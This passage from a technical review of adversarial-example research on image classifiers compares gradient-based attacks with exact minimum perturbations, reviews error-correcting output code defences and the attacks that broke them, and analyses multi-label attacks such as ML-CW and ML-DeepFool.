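On a real network, even an attack with a good objective can miss the smallest change because the gradients vary across inputs. Researchers need the true minimum to measure how far the attack misses it. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that attacking networks built from ReLUs, units that output the larger of their input and zero, is NP-hard in general. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case, and researchers have computed exact minima mainly for small networks.

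In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested the Carlini-Wagner attack on an MNIST network with 72 hidden units. They used Reluplex, a solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. Starting from the distance that Carlini-Wagner had reached, they repeatedly narrowed the range in which the smallest adversarial distance could lie, until it was less than 0.001 wide. They did this for ten images and all nine wrong classes, using both L∞ distance (the largest change to any pixel) and L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes).

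| Network and distance | Runs finished | Carlini-Wagner average | Exact average | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the improvements for individual attacks, so it may not match the difference between the two average distances. Only six runs finished for the ordinary network with L1, which is too few for a useful comparison. The finished runs are also not a random sample. For the ordinary network with L∞, the Carlini-Wagner distance averaged 0.042 on the finished runs but 0.063 on all 90.

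In many cases the gap was much larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the best result from gradient descent. Carlini and colleagues traced these gaps to local minima. Gradient descent found the exact solution when they first moved the image slightly towards it, but starting with a random step did not help much. The objective was therefore adequate in these cases, but gradient descent had searched in the wrong direction.

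Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact checks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They represented the network as linear constraints, with an on-off variable for each ReLU that could be active or inactive for inputs within the allowed range. They compared the solver with projected gradient descent (PGD), an untargeted attack that takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the change within a fixed limit.

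PGD missed a larger share of the vulnerable images when the limit was larger. With an L∞ limit of 0.1 on MNIST, the solver showed that one network could be wrong on 4.38% of the test images, and PGD found 4.11%. With a limit of 0.4, on a network of the same design trained for that limit, the figures were 48.98% and 39.22%. These percentages include images the networks misclassified without any attack. Excluding those, PGD found about 89% of the vulnerable images in the first case and 57% in the second. It failed most often when an image's smallest adversarial change was close to the limit, which leaves little room for a successful change.

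Marro and Lombardi later used the same solver on a much larger sample, with 18 small networks and about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran seven attacks on every image, including Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, PGD and uniform noise, and kept the smallest successful change. On average, its L∞ distance exceeded the true minimum by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. Averages for individual networks ranged from 0.3% to 8.8%. With faster attack settings, the overall averages were 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

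These are good results for gradient-based attacks, but they come from a combination of methods tested on networks with at most about 80,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver had not established the exact minimum.

None of the three studies tested an attack that raises only the target's logit, and none of these comparisons measured Euclidean length. The comparisons support the claim that difference attacks can come close to the minimum, but they do not test the 1.41 ratio. The smaller Euclidean change that Ozbulak and colleagues got from their difference attack on ResNet-50 is more direct evidence for the linear model, although they did not know the true minimum.

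### Minimum-distortion attacks on larger networks

On larger networks, researchers compare attacks with one another instead. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The table gives the attacks' optimality scores for Euclidean distance on five CIFAR-10 networks. These scores compare the changes each attack found with the smallest found by any attack. For Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, the table uses the best-scoring implementation on each network.

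| Network's defence | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 67.2% | 98.9% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 95.5% | 50.0% | 98.4% |
| Adversarial training meant to resist unseen attacks | 95.2% | 27.1% | 98.0% |
| Certified defence | 60.3% | 58.0% | 88.7% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0% | 1.2% | 95.8% |

Let ε₀ be the distance at which the combined results of all the attacks succeed on every image. An attack that succeeds at distance d earns ε₀ − d for that image, or nothing if d is greater than ε₀. The score is the attack's total divided by the total for the best known changes. A score of 96% therefore doesn't always mean that the changes were 4% too long. They are 12% too long on average if the best known changes average a quarter of ε₀, and 4% too long if they average half of ε₀.

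DeepFool's low scores show how much the curvature of real boundaries matters. Its step is optimal in the linear model, but it did much worse than Carlini-Wagner even on the undefended network. DeepFool stops soon after it crosses a boundary and does not search for a nearer crossing. It also takes much less computation. On the undefended network, the original implementation used about 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, while the best Carlini-Wagner implementation used about 1,000 of each.

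Implementation matters almost as much as the choice between these two attacks. On the undefended network, different versions of Carlini-Wagner scored from 65.3% to 96.0%, and the lowest-scoring version used only about 200 forward passes. Cinà and colleagues also shortened the usual search over c in most versions to fit the limit. A poor Carlini-Wagner result can therefore be due to the implementation rather than the objective.

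The loss may matter too. On ImageNet, two implementations of an attack called APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2% for Euclidean distance. Cinà and colleagues note that the better one used a rescaled logit difference as its loss and the other used cross-entropy. But on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, the two implementations scored within about three points of each other, so the loss may not explain the whole difference on ImageNet.

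Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalised the gradient or used a similar operation, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the length of the gradient. None of the first-place attacks kept a fixed step size. Small steps near the end help an attack settle close to the boundary. The smallest known changes could still be larger than the true minima, since AttackBench has no exact solutions for these networks.

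### The cost of choosing the class as images get larger

AttackBench and the larger exact-minimum study both used untargeted attacks, which don't show how much farther an attacker must go to reach a chosen class. In the three-class example above, a change of length 0.71 is enough to make the rival win, but making the target win takes 4.55. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured this difference at several image resolutions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

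They built three datasets by shrinking large photographs and generated images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. The tasks were to distinguish 15 kinds of vegetable seed, to distinguish 30 kinds of food, and to identify which of 10 image generators had made a picture. For each dataset and resolution, they tested four network designs, each with no defence and with each of three defences, for 192 networks in all.

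Their attack was a form of PGD with a limit too large to have any effect. It followed the gradient in small steps and stopped at the first success. They recorded the MSE at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of the images, and compared targeted with untargeted attacks on the most robust network at each resolution. The next table gives the square roots of their MSE ratios, which are ratios of length. The first figure uses the success rate averaged over all target classes, and the figure in brackets is for the hardest target.

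| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 1.95 (2.50) | 1.82 (2.12) | 1.47 (1.72) | 1.50 (1.77) |
| Food | 1.89 (2.34) | 1.78 (2.24) | 1.71 (2.04) | 1.62 (2.10) |
| Image generators | 1.86 (2.54) | 1.51 (1.85) | 1.59 (1.93) | 1.97 (2.55) |

Choosing the class made the change roughly one and a half to two times as long on average. The food results are the clearest evidence that this ratio falls as resolution increases, because the most robust network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every size. In the other two datasets, the most robust network changed with resolution, so the ratios reflect both image size and differences between networks. For image generators, the ratio was higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

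A targeted attack must change an image more than an untargeted one, and whether that extra change grows with resolution depends on how one measures it. On the food images, the extra MSE fell from 8.05 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.24 × 10⁻⁵ as the resolution rose. But MSE divides by the number of input values, which grew from 12,288 to 480,000. In Euclidean length, the extra distance rose from about 1.7 to 3.2. It fell relative to the untargeted change only because the untargeted change grew faster, from about 2.0 to 5.2.

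Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the extra change needed to reach a chosen class shrinks toward zero, in relative terms, as the number of input values grows. They assume that every class's region takes up at least a fixed share V₀ of the space of possible images, and that images of each class are not too tightly concentrated. Under these assumptions, reaching the chosen region takes an extra length of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), regardless of resolution. With 30 regions of equal size, this is only about 1.04.

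The paper's own data violate the second assumption. For vegetable seeds, the estimated volume of each class shrank roughly as exp(−0.80n) at 32 × 32 pixels and exp(−2.91n) at 96 × 96, where n is the number of input values. With classes this concentrated, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence for a falling penalty on real images therefore comes from the experiments, chiefly the one on food.

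These ratios also put an upper bound on how much longer than necessary the targeted changes were. The smallest untargeted change is never longer than the smallest targeted one, so if the untargeted changes were close to their minimum, the targeted changes on the largest food images were at most about 1.6 times as long as necessary. The true excess could be much smaller, because some of the extra length is needed to reach a particular class. The bound is somewhat uncertain because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but fixed it for the targeted one. They also do not state which loss the attack used, so we cannot tell whether raising only the target's logit would have stayed within the same limit.

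## Error-correcting output codes: a class decided by many outputs

In an ECOC classifier, every output affects other classes as well as the target. The tanh keeps each output between −1 and 1, so changing one output can shift a class's correlation by at most 2, and an attacker has to change several. This was Verma and Swami's reason for proposing codes as a defence. Later attacks still broke their classifiers, but Carlini-Wagner was much less effective than some others.

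### The case for codes as a defence

The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of places in which they differ. For two one-hot codewords it is always 2, however many classes there are. Dietterich and Bakiri, who brought output codes into machine learning in the 1990s, wanted larger distances so that a classifier could correct ordinary mistakes. If every pair of codewords differs in at least d places, the correct codeword remains the nearest one after any ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ outputs flip. With ten classes and 16 outputs, Plotkin's bound limits d to 8. Hadamard codewords reach that limit, so they can correct three errors.

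Verma and Swami applied this idea to deliberate attacks. Under the first-order approximation, a code that requires a larger change in the logits also requires a larger change to the image, provided that ‖J‖ stays about the same. They report that ‖J‖ was about the same across softmax and code-based networks on several datasets.

This argument gives only a lower bound, and the actual cost depends on the directions of the outputs' gradients. Suppose that five logits must each move by u and that their gradients all have length a. Point each gradient the way its logit has to move, and let ρ be the cosine between any two of them. In the linear model, the shortest change that moves all five has length

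(u/a) · √(5 / (1 + 4ρ))

The required perturbation is 2.24u/a when ρ is 0, 1.29u/a when ρ is 0.5, and u/a when ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, the gradients line up completely, so moving five outputs takes no larger a perturbation than moving one.

Verma and Swami recognized that an input that causes an error in one output often causes errors in others, so they trained four separate networks for each Hadamard code, each producing a quarter of the outputs. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that their classifiers still got right under untargeted attack. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.031.

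| Classifier | Networks | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | 1 | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8% |
| Hadamard, 16 outputs | 1 | 86.6% | 9.9% | 8% |
| One-hot, logistic | 2 | 87.7% | 10.0% | 24% |
| Hadamard, 16 outputs | 4 | 88.8% | 51.5% | 76% |
| Hadamard, 32 outputs | 4 | 89.1% | 57.4% | 78% |
| Hadamard, 64 outputs | 4 | 89.6% | 60.1% | 76% |
| One-hot, adversarially trained | 1 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 8% |

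On this dataset, a single network with Hadamard codewords did no better against the Carlini-Wagner attack than one with softmax. Large gains appeared only when Verma and Swami combined the code with separate networks. On MNIST, the code helped even in a single network, raising accuracy under PGD from 8.2% to 42.1%. Using separate networks raised it further, to 92.9%.

Zhang and colleagues say that Carlini-Wagner's success rate in the CIFAR-10 result fell from 100% to 29%. Verma and Swami's own figures imply a fall from 92% to between 22% and 24%, if every wrong answer counts as a success, including those on images the classifiers got wrong without any attack.

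### How many of 16 outputs have to change

Suppose a classifier's 16 outputs exactly match the true class's codeword, so the true class has a correlation of 16. The target's codeword agrees with the true class's in 8 places and differs in 8, so the target's correlation is 0. Flipping an output where the codewords differ lowers the true class's correlation by 2 and raises the target's by 2, which narrows the gap by 4. Flipping an output where they agree lowers both correlations by 2 and leaves the gap unchanged.

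| Differing outputs flipped | True class | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

No single output can change the answer. Four flips produce a tie, and any five of the eight make the target win.

With four flips, the choice of outputs also matters. Any third class's codeword differs from the true class's in 8 places, and exactly 4 of these are among the 8 where the true class and the target differ. If the attacker flips those four, the third class's correlation also rises from 0 to 8, and three classes tie. When all 16 codewords are in use, 14 of the 70 possible choices of four outputs have this effect. A fifth flip breaks the tie by raising the target to 10 and lowering the third class to 6.

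Real attacks move logits, and they do not have to flip a score completely. Suppose every logit is 3 or −3, the values Verma and Swami use to illustrate their decoder, and all the gradients are orthogonal with length 1. The next table shows the change needed for a tie when the attacker moves some of the 8 differing logits by equal amounts and leaves the rest alone. A logit counts as positive while it matches the true codeword and negative once it crosses to the target's side.

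| Logits moved | Value they end at | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.00 | 12.00 |
| 5 | −0.69 | 8.25 |
| 6 | −0.34 | 8.19 |
| 7 | −0.14 | 8.32 |
| 8 | 0 | 8.49 |

Flipping as few outputs as possible is the least efficient choice here. A score changes fastest when its logit is near zero, so the attacker does better by moving six logits slightly past zero than by pushing four to −3.

The same movement of 8.19 would be enough to defeat a one-hot classifier with orthogonal gradients if only one class were ahead of the target, by 11.6. So whether a code makes the attacker move the logits further than a one-hot classifier does depends on the size of each network's logits as well as on the Hamming distance.

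### Why Carlini-Wagner has trouble with correlations

The original Carlini-Wagner attack compares two logits, a comparison that is meaningless when individual logits do not stand for classes. A defence can then look strong only because the attack uses the wrong objective. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a random codeword of 128 numbers between −1 and 1 and trained a network with tanh outputs to reproduce it. The original attack reached the chosen class on about 36% of CIFAR-10 images. When they changed the objective to compare distances to the codewords, success rose to between 86% and 87%. On MNIST it rose from 0.6% to as much as 77.2%. Both versions succeeded on every image when the classifier was one-hot.

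Zhang and colleagues adapted Carlini-Wagner to Hadamard codes by replacing the logits with correlations. In the notation used earlier for Carlini-Wagner, their version is

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · max(ρ_r − ρ_t, −κ)

where ρ_t is the target's correlation and ρ_r is the largest correlation of any other class. The difference ρ_r − ρ_t falls below zero exactly when the target has the largest correlation, which is the decoder's own rule. The attack therefore has the right success condition, and its weakness must lie in the search.

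The gradient suggests one reason. Write C_ri for place i of class r's codeword. Then

∇(ρ_r − ρ_t) = Σ_i (C_ri − C_ti) · (1 − tanh² z_i) · ∇z_i

The first factor is 2 or −2 where the two codewords differ and 0 elsewhere, so the attack rightly gives no weight to outputs on which they agree. The second factor is the slope of the tanh, which is 1 at a logit of 0, 0.42 at 1, about 0.01 at 3 and about 0.00002 at 6. The attack therefore gives the most weight to uncertain outputs and almost none to confident ones.

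Suppose three of the eight differing outputs start near 1 and the other five near 6. The attack quickly flips the three near 1, but this still leaves a gap of about 4. As those three saturate at their new values, their slopes also shrink, and every remaining direction has a tiny gradient. The softmax scores caused the same problem for Carlini and Wagner's f2, f3 and f4, and here too no single value of c works for the whole search.

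The objective also accounts for only one rival class at a time. A step that improves the comparison with the true class can raise a third class, as in the three-way tie, and the attack then has to counter that class. Zhang and colleagues blame the correlations' low sensitivity to input changes, but they did not measure how much each of these problems contributes.

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested the effect of the tanh more directly. They ran untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on nine ECOC classifiers for CIFAR-10, with and without the tanh. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack by only 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points (from 30.5% to 27.0% on their most robust classifier), so saturation was a minor obstacle in these networks.

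The result may not carry over to Zhang and colleagues' networks. Philippon and Gagné trained each output with a hinge loss, which stops falling once a correct logit reaches 1. The tanh still has a slope of 0.42 at 1, so their outputs may have been far less saturated than those of other ECOC classifiers. In a targeted attack, the attacker also has less freedom to choose outputs that are easy to flip.

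### Pushing the worst-matching output

Zhang and colleagues noticed that they could change one output of an ECOC classifier while the others stayed almost the same. Their own attack uses this fact and works directly on the logits. If t_i is place i of the target's codeword, the product t_i z_i is positive when output i has the sign the target needs. The attack looks for the output where this product is smallest:

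minimise ‖δ‖₂ − c · min(2 · min_i t_i z_i, κ)

At each step, the second term pushes only the worst-matching output. Once that output has improved enough, another becomes the worst and the term pushes that one instead. The objective has no tanh, so a confident wrong output gets as strong a gradient as an uncertain one, apart from differences in the network.

With κ = 0, the objective requires every output to have the target's sign, although the decoder would accept five of the eight differing outputs. In the linear example, bringing all eight logits to zero takes a change of length 8.49, only 4% more than the shortest change that produces a tie, which has length 8.19. The excess length grows with the logits' size, because when they are large, moving five of them just past zero is enough. Even for extremely large logits, though, the change is only √(8/5) ≈ 1.26 times as long as necessary.

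The implementation further reduces the waste by checking the classifier's prediction after every step and keeping the smallest change that has produced the target class, even if some outputs still have the wrong sign.

The experiments used three classification tasks, with 300 images and random targets for each. The traffic-sign classifier (GTSRB) had 32 classes and 32 outputs, and the CIFAR-10 and MNIST classifiers each had ten classes and 16 outputs. All outputs shared the first six layers of a VGG-16 network, and each had ten further layers of its own. The search column gives the starting value of c, the number of values tried and the number of steps at each value. Each result is a success rate followed by a PSNR in decibels.

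| Dataset | Search | New attack, ECOC | Carlini-Wagner, ECOC | Carlini-Wagner, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.0001, 5, 100 | 40.3%, 41.43 | 7.0%, 48.80 | 25.5%, 46.82 |
| GTSRB | 0.01, 5, 500 | 70.6%, 39.85 | 20.0%, 43.94 | 61%, 43.41 |
| GTSRB | 0.1, 10, 2000 | 93.3%, 38.97 | 42.3%, 39.20 | 81.5%, 42.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001, 5, 100 | 69.3%, 38.59 | 53.6%, 39.71 | 92.5%, 40.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001, 10, 500 | 95.0%, 38.39 | 82.6%, 37.55 | 100%, 40.30 |
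| CIFAR-10 | 0.1, 10, 2000 | 98.6%, 38.41 | 92.6%, 36.97 | 100%, 39.99 |
| MNIST | 0.001, 10, 100 | 29.3%, 21.26 | 26%, 21.19 | 1.5%, 32.48 |
| MNIST | 0.001, 10, 500 | 55.6%, 21.91 | 43.6%, 20.37 | 40.5%, 24.29 |
| MNIST | 0.1, 10, 2000 | 72.3%, 22.35 | 57.6%, 20.35 | 78%, 25.29 |

The new attack had a higher success rate against ECOC in every setting. Its advantage was largest on traffic signs, where the codewords differ in 16 places and an attack must fully flip nine of them for the target class to win. With the longest search on CIFAR-10, the new attack also changed the images less. Its PSNR was 1.44 dB higher, so Carlini-Wagner's average MSE was about 39% larger.

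Carlini-Wagner's results depended heavily on the search, and on traffic signs its success rate rose sixfold from the shortest search to the longest. The range of c may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm multiplies c by ten after each failed round, so five rounds from 0.0001 get no higher than 1, while ten rounds from 0.1 can reach 10⁸. If Carlini-Wagner followed the same schedule, the attack could easily have needed a larger c where tanh is flat than the short searches allowed. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack still failed on more than half the traffic signs in the longest search.

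The search was also limited for reasons unrelated to codes. In the one-hot column, Carlini-Wagner reached only 78% on MNIST and 81.5% on traffic signs, even with 2,000 steps. The same kind of objective succeeded every time in Carlini and Wagner's own MNIST test, which ran much longer. The networks differed, but a longer search would probably have raised the 78% and 81.5% figures.

The two attacks may have differed in gradient normalisation as well as in their objectives. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm divides each gradient by its length before taking a step, which alone would help an attack cross a flat region. They did not test correlation-level Carlini-Wagner with and without this normalisation, so their tables do not separate its effect from that of the worst-output objective.

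Successful attacks on the ECOC classifiers did have somewhat larger perturbations. In the longest searches, the new attack's average MSE against ECOC was 1.4 times that of Carlini-Wagner against the one-hot classifier on CIFAR-10, and 2.3 times on traffic signs. Because MSE is a squared measure, this makes the perturbations about 1.2 and 1.5 times as long. On traffic signs, some of the extra distortion may come from harder images, since the new attack succeeded more often.

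Zhang and colleagues also tried an older attack called LOTS, which moves all the logits towards values taken from real images of the target class. It roughly matched the new attack on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better on MNIST, in about a tenth of the time, but it reached only 42% on traffic signs. So an attack can move every output and still do poorly. LOTS has to bring the logits close to particular values, whereas the new attack with κ = 0 only has to give them the right signs, which is a much looser condition.

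Verma and Swami had claimed another advantage for codes. Their classifiers often assigned low probabilities to the classes they predicted for adversarial images, which could help a defender spot them. Zhang and colleagues removed most of this advantage by raising κ. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0 to 5 increased the target's average probability from 0.546 to 0.993, above the 0.908 that the classifier gave the true class on clean images. The PSNR fell from 38.53 to 35.40 dB, so the MSE roughly doubled, and the success rate fell from 88.0% to 82.7%.

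### Breaking the original defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran untargeted attacks on Verma and Swami's classifiers. They found it suspicious that accuracy stayed near 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Changes of that size can turn any image uniform grey, so a good attack should leave almost no correct answers. Verma and Swami had instead taken the steep fall in accuracy on the same curve as evidence that their gradients were sound.

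Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which squashed each output, took a logarithm and applied a softmax before the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable and gives an attack poor gradients. They removed the squashing and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a logit-difference loss from Carlini and Wagner. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, used five random starts for each and kept any successful adversarial example found at any step. This brought accuracy below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.

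This result casts doubt on the idea that attacks on codes must set a separate condition on every output. Without the squashing, a class's score is in effect the inner product of its codeword with the raw logits, and the attack still compares only two classes at a time. In the linear example, it would move all eight logits where the two codewords differ by equal amounts and bring the two classes to a tie with a change of length 8.49, as Zhang and colleagues' attack does.

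The raw inner product does not perfectly predict the decoder's answer. Moving a single logit from 3 to −21 would close the whole gap between the raw scores but flip only one output. Gradient steps avoid this as long as several outputs respond about equally, because they spread the movement among those outputs. If one output responds much more strongly than the others, the attack can keep pushing it to no benefit after it has flipped.

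Tramèr and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed limit, so their result does not show how close the attack came to the smallest possible change. Their attack was also untargeted, which makes it easier than the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tables. JMA, a later targeted attack on codes, took a different approach by solving for the outputs together.

### Later codes and tests

Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Neural Network*, trained all the outputs jointly and added a loss term to make them rely on different features. They also chose codewords so that each output separates the classes differently. Otherwise two outputs may learn nearly the same task, and one change to the image can flip both. Their 30-output classifier kept 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 0.04, and 80.8% under Carlini-Wagner.

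Song and colleagues also retested Verma and Swami's 16-output classifier and got 63.1% accuracy under PGD. This is hard to reconcile with Tramèr and colleagues' result of less than 5% at a smaller perturbation limit. Song and colleagues removed the unstable logarithm and used the logit-difference loss, but they do not report trying to remove the tanh, attack each wrong class separately or restart from several points. Their figures for both classifiers are therefore probably too high.

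Philippon and Gagné instead gave each output its own network. For comparison, they built classifiers in which two or four outputs shared most of their layers. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest untargeted attack of each kind, with perturbations limited to 0.031 per pixel value or a Euclidean length of 1.0.

| Outputs | Outputs sharing layers | Per-pixel limit | Euclidean limit |
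|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 16 | 2 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 16 | None | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| 32 | 4 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 32 | None | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| 64 | 4 | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 64 | None | 23.6% | 16.3% |

Ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 one-hot networks ended near 0%, so the number of networks alone does not explain the gain. Longer codes did not help the fully separate networks, although a 64-output code can correct far more errors than a 16-output code. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the longer codes contained more outputs with similar tasks.

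They also counted the outputs each attack flipped. When outputs shared layers, the most common count was the full distance between two codewords (8 for the 16-output code). With separate networks, the counts shifted towards the minimum needed for an error. This fits the geometry above. Shared layers tend to align the gradients, so a change to the input that flips four or five outputs needs to grow only a little to flip the others.

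Song and colleagues found that sharing layers had the opposite effect. Their classifier kept 71.6% accuracy under PGD with shared layers and 51.1% without, which they attributed to overfitting in the larger network. Philippon and Gagné used stronger attacks, so their result deserves more weight. But they too don't describe attacking each wrong class separately from several starting points, the additions that let Tramèr and colleagues reduce accuracy from below 20% to below 5%. The true robustness of the separate networks may therefore be well under 26%.

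Adversarial training improved these classifiers more than longer codes did. When Philippon and Gagné trained each of 16 separate networks on attacks against its own output, accuracy under PGD rose to 41.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.8% to 80.7%. Training on attacks against the whole classifier gave 34.2% accuracy under PGD. An attack on the whole classifier can succeed by fooling only some of the outputs, so many of the networks receive training images that were not designed to fool them.

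Codes helped little in black-box tests. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, trained a substitute network on the defended classifier's predictions, attacked the substitute and tried the resulting images on the original. On CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami's defence did worse than no defence unless the attacker had only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it did about 7 percentage points better than no defence on average.

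More recent work has tried learning the codewords from data. Chou and Chen (2025) tested three such methods in *Contrastive ECOC*. On CIFAR-10, their classifiers kept between 2.4% and 14.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. On traffic signs, the method that resisted PGD best kept 13.0%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 57.9%. Chou and Chen used only PGD and a single-step attack, so a stronger attack could lower these figures.

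*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) extends Hadamard codes to object detection and to segmentation, which labels every pixel, and uses the redundant outputs to detect attacks. This resembles an exercise that Tramèr and colleagues set their readers, in which a classifier rejects any input whose outputs do not all agree with one codeword. An attack that stops after five of eight flips would fail against that rule. Zhang and colleagues' attack already aims to give every output the target's sign, which the rule would make necessary.

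## Multi-label and ranked targets: a condition on every output

A multi-label classifier lacks the error tolerance of an output code. Every combination of output signs is a valid answer, so a single wrong output misses the target. Attackers of one-hot classifiers face a similar problem if they want to choose the ten highest-ranked classes instead of only the first.

### One inequality per label

Write t_j for the sign that the attacker wants for label j, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. The full target requires

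t_j z_j ≥ 0 for every label j

Tondi and colleagues use this form to avoid comparing the target with all the other 2ⁿ − 1 sets of labels. Some of the n inequalities apply to labels that must change, and the rest to labels that must stay as they are. A label that must stay already meets its condition, so it makes the attack harder only if the attack would otherwise push it across its threshold.

In the earlier example, the logits are (2.0, −0.5, 1.0, −1.5), so labels 1 and 3 are present. Suppose the attacker wants to add only label 4, the gradients of labels 2 and 4 have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and the other two labels are unaffected. Raising z_4 by 1.5 along its own gradient also raises z_2 by 0.75, to 0.25, so the classifier reports label 2 as well and the attack fails. The smallest change that adds label 4 without adding label 2 has length 1.53 instead of 1.50. If the cosine is 0.9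 and z_2 starts at −0.1, that length rises to 3.24. Labels for objects that look alike, such as "car" and "truck", could have gradients this closely aligned.

In the simplest case, every logit is a distance m from zero and all the gradients are orthogonal with length a. Flipping one label then takes an input change of length m/a. Flipping k labels takes √k times that length, so the MSE is k times as large. Raising a single logit, which is close to optimal on many one-hot classifiers, flips only one of the k labels.

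Shared features can make the required MSE lower or higher than this. Suppose "chair" and "dining table" often appear together and their gradients have a cosine of 0.9. With equal margins, adding both labels requires 1.05 times the MSE of adding one. Adding the chair while removing the table requires 20 times the MSE of adding one, because the attacker has to move two nearly parallel outputs in opposite directions. The next section gives the general formula.

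### A hinge term for every label

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) adapts two one-hot attacks to this problem. The attacker chooses a set A of labels to change and a set B of labels to keep, and any other labels are free to change or stay the same. For example, a spammer might want a system to miss the advertising in an image but still label it as scenery.

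Their multi-label Carlini-Wagner attack, ML-CW, minimises

‖δ‖ + λ Σ_j max(0, v_j)

where the sum runs over A and B, and v_j is the distance by which label j's score lies on the wrong side of its threshold. The attack tries ten values of λ, starting at 10⁵, with up to 1,000 steps at each. It keeps the image that meets the most conditions and, if there is a tie, the one with the smaller change.

The objective covers all the labels together. If the outputs were linear and λ were large enough, its minimum would be the smallest change that meets every condition. That minimum is hard to reach because each gradient step gives equal weight to the score gradients of all the labels whose conditions fail. A kept label adds nothing to the step until it crosses its threshold, when its term switches on and pushes it back. When labels conflict, the attack can waste steps going back and forth between them,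 as in the earlier example with two rivals.

Song and colleagues applied the hinge to scores after the logistic function, whose slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. Confident labels therefore contribute little to the gradient. Tondi and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by using logits, and that adds a margin so that labels do not have to stop exactly at the threshold.

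### Solving for the labels as equations

The other attack, ML-DeepFool, replaces the classifier with its linear approximation and solves for all the labels at once. It uses a pseudo-inverse of the Jacobian to find the shortest change that satisfies a set of linear equations. But the attacker's conditions are inequalities, and treating them as equations moves every label in A and B to its threshold, including those that were supposed to stay where they were.

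If the labels are independent and have equal margins, this makes the change √(n/k) times as long as necessary when the attacker wants to flip k of n labels, or 3.2 times for two labels out of 20. The printed algorithm also adds the whole accumulated change to the image at each step, instead of only the newest part. This appears to be another flaw, and it would increase the distortion further if the code did the same.

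Song and colleagues tested their attacks on an Inception v3 network with the 20 labels of the PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012 photo collections. They used 1,000 images for which the network had predicted all 20 labels correctly. In one test, the attacker had to remove one label, add another and keep the other 18. In the second, the attacker had to flip all 20. The table gives the root-mean-square change on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the share of labels in A that did not flip ("missed") and the share of labels in B that flipped by mistake ("disturbed").

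| Dataset | Attack | Change, 2 flips | Missed | Disturbed | Change, 20 flips | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-CW | 2.45 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 9.19 | 55.1% |
| VOC 2007 | ML-DeepFool | 11.07 | 71.5% | 0.8% | 19.23 | 91.6% |
| VOC 2007 | Rank II | 5.22 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.29 | 87.6% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-CW | 2.39 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 9.97 | 5.2% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-DeepFool | 10.22 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 20.54 | 91.2% |
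| VOC 2012 | Rank II | 5.39 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 4.83 | 90.3% |

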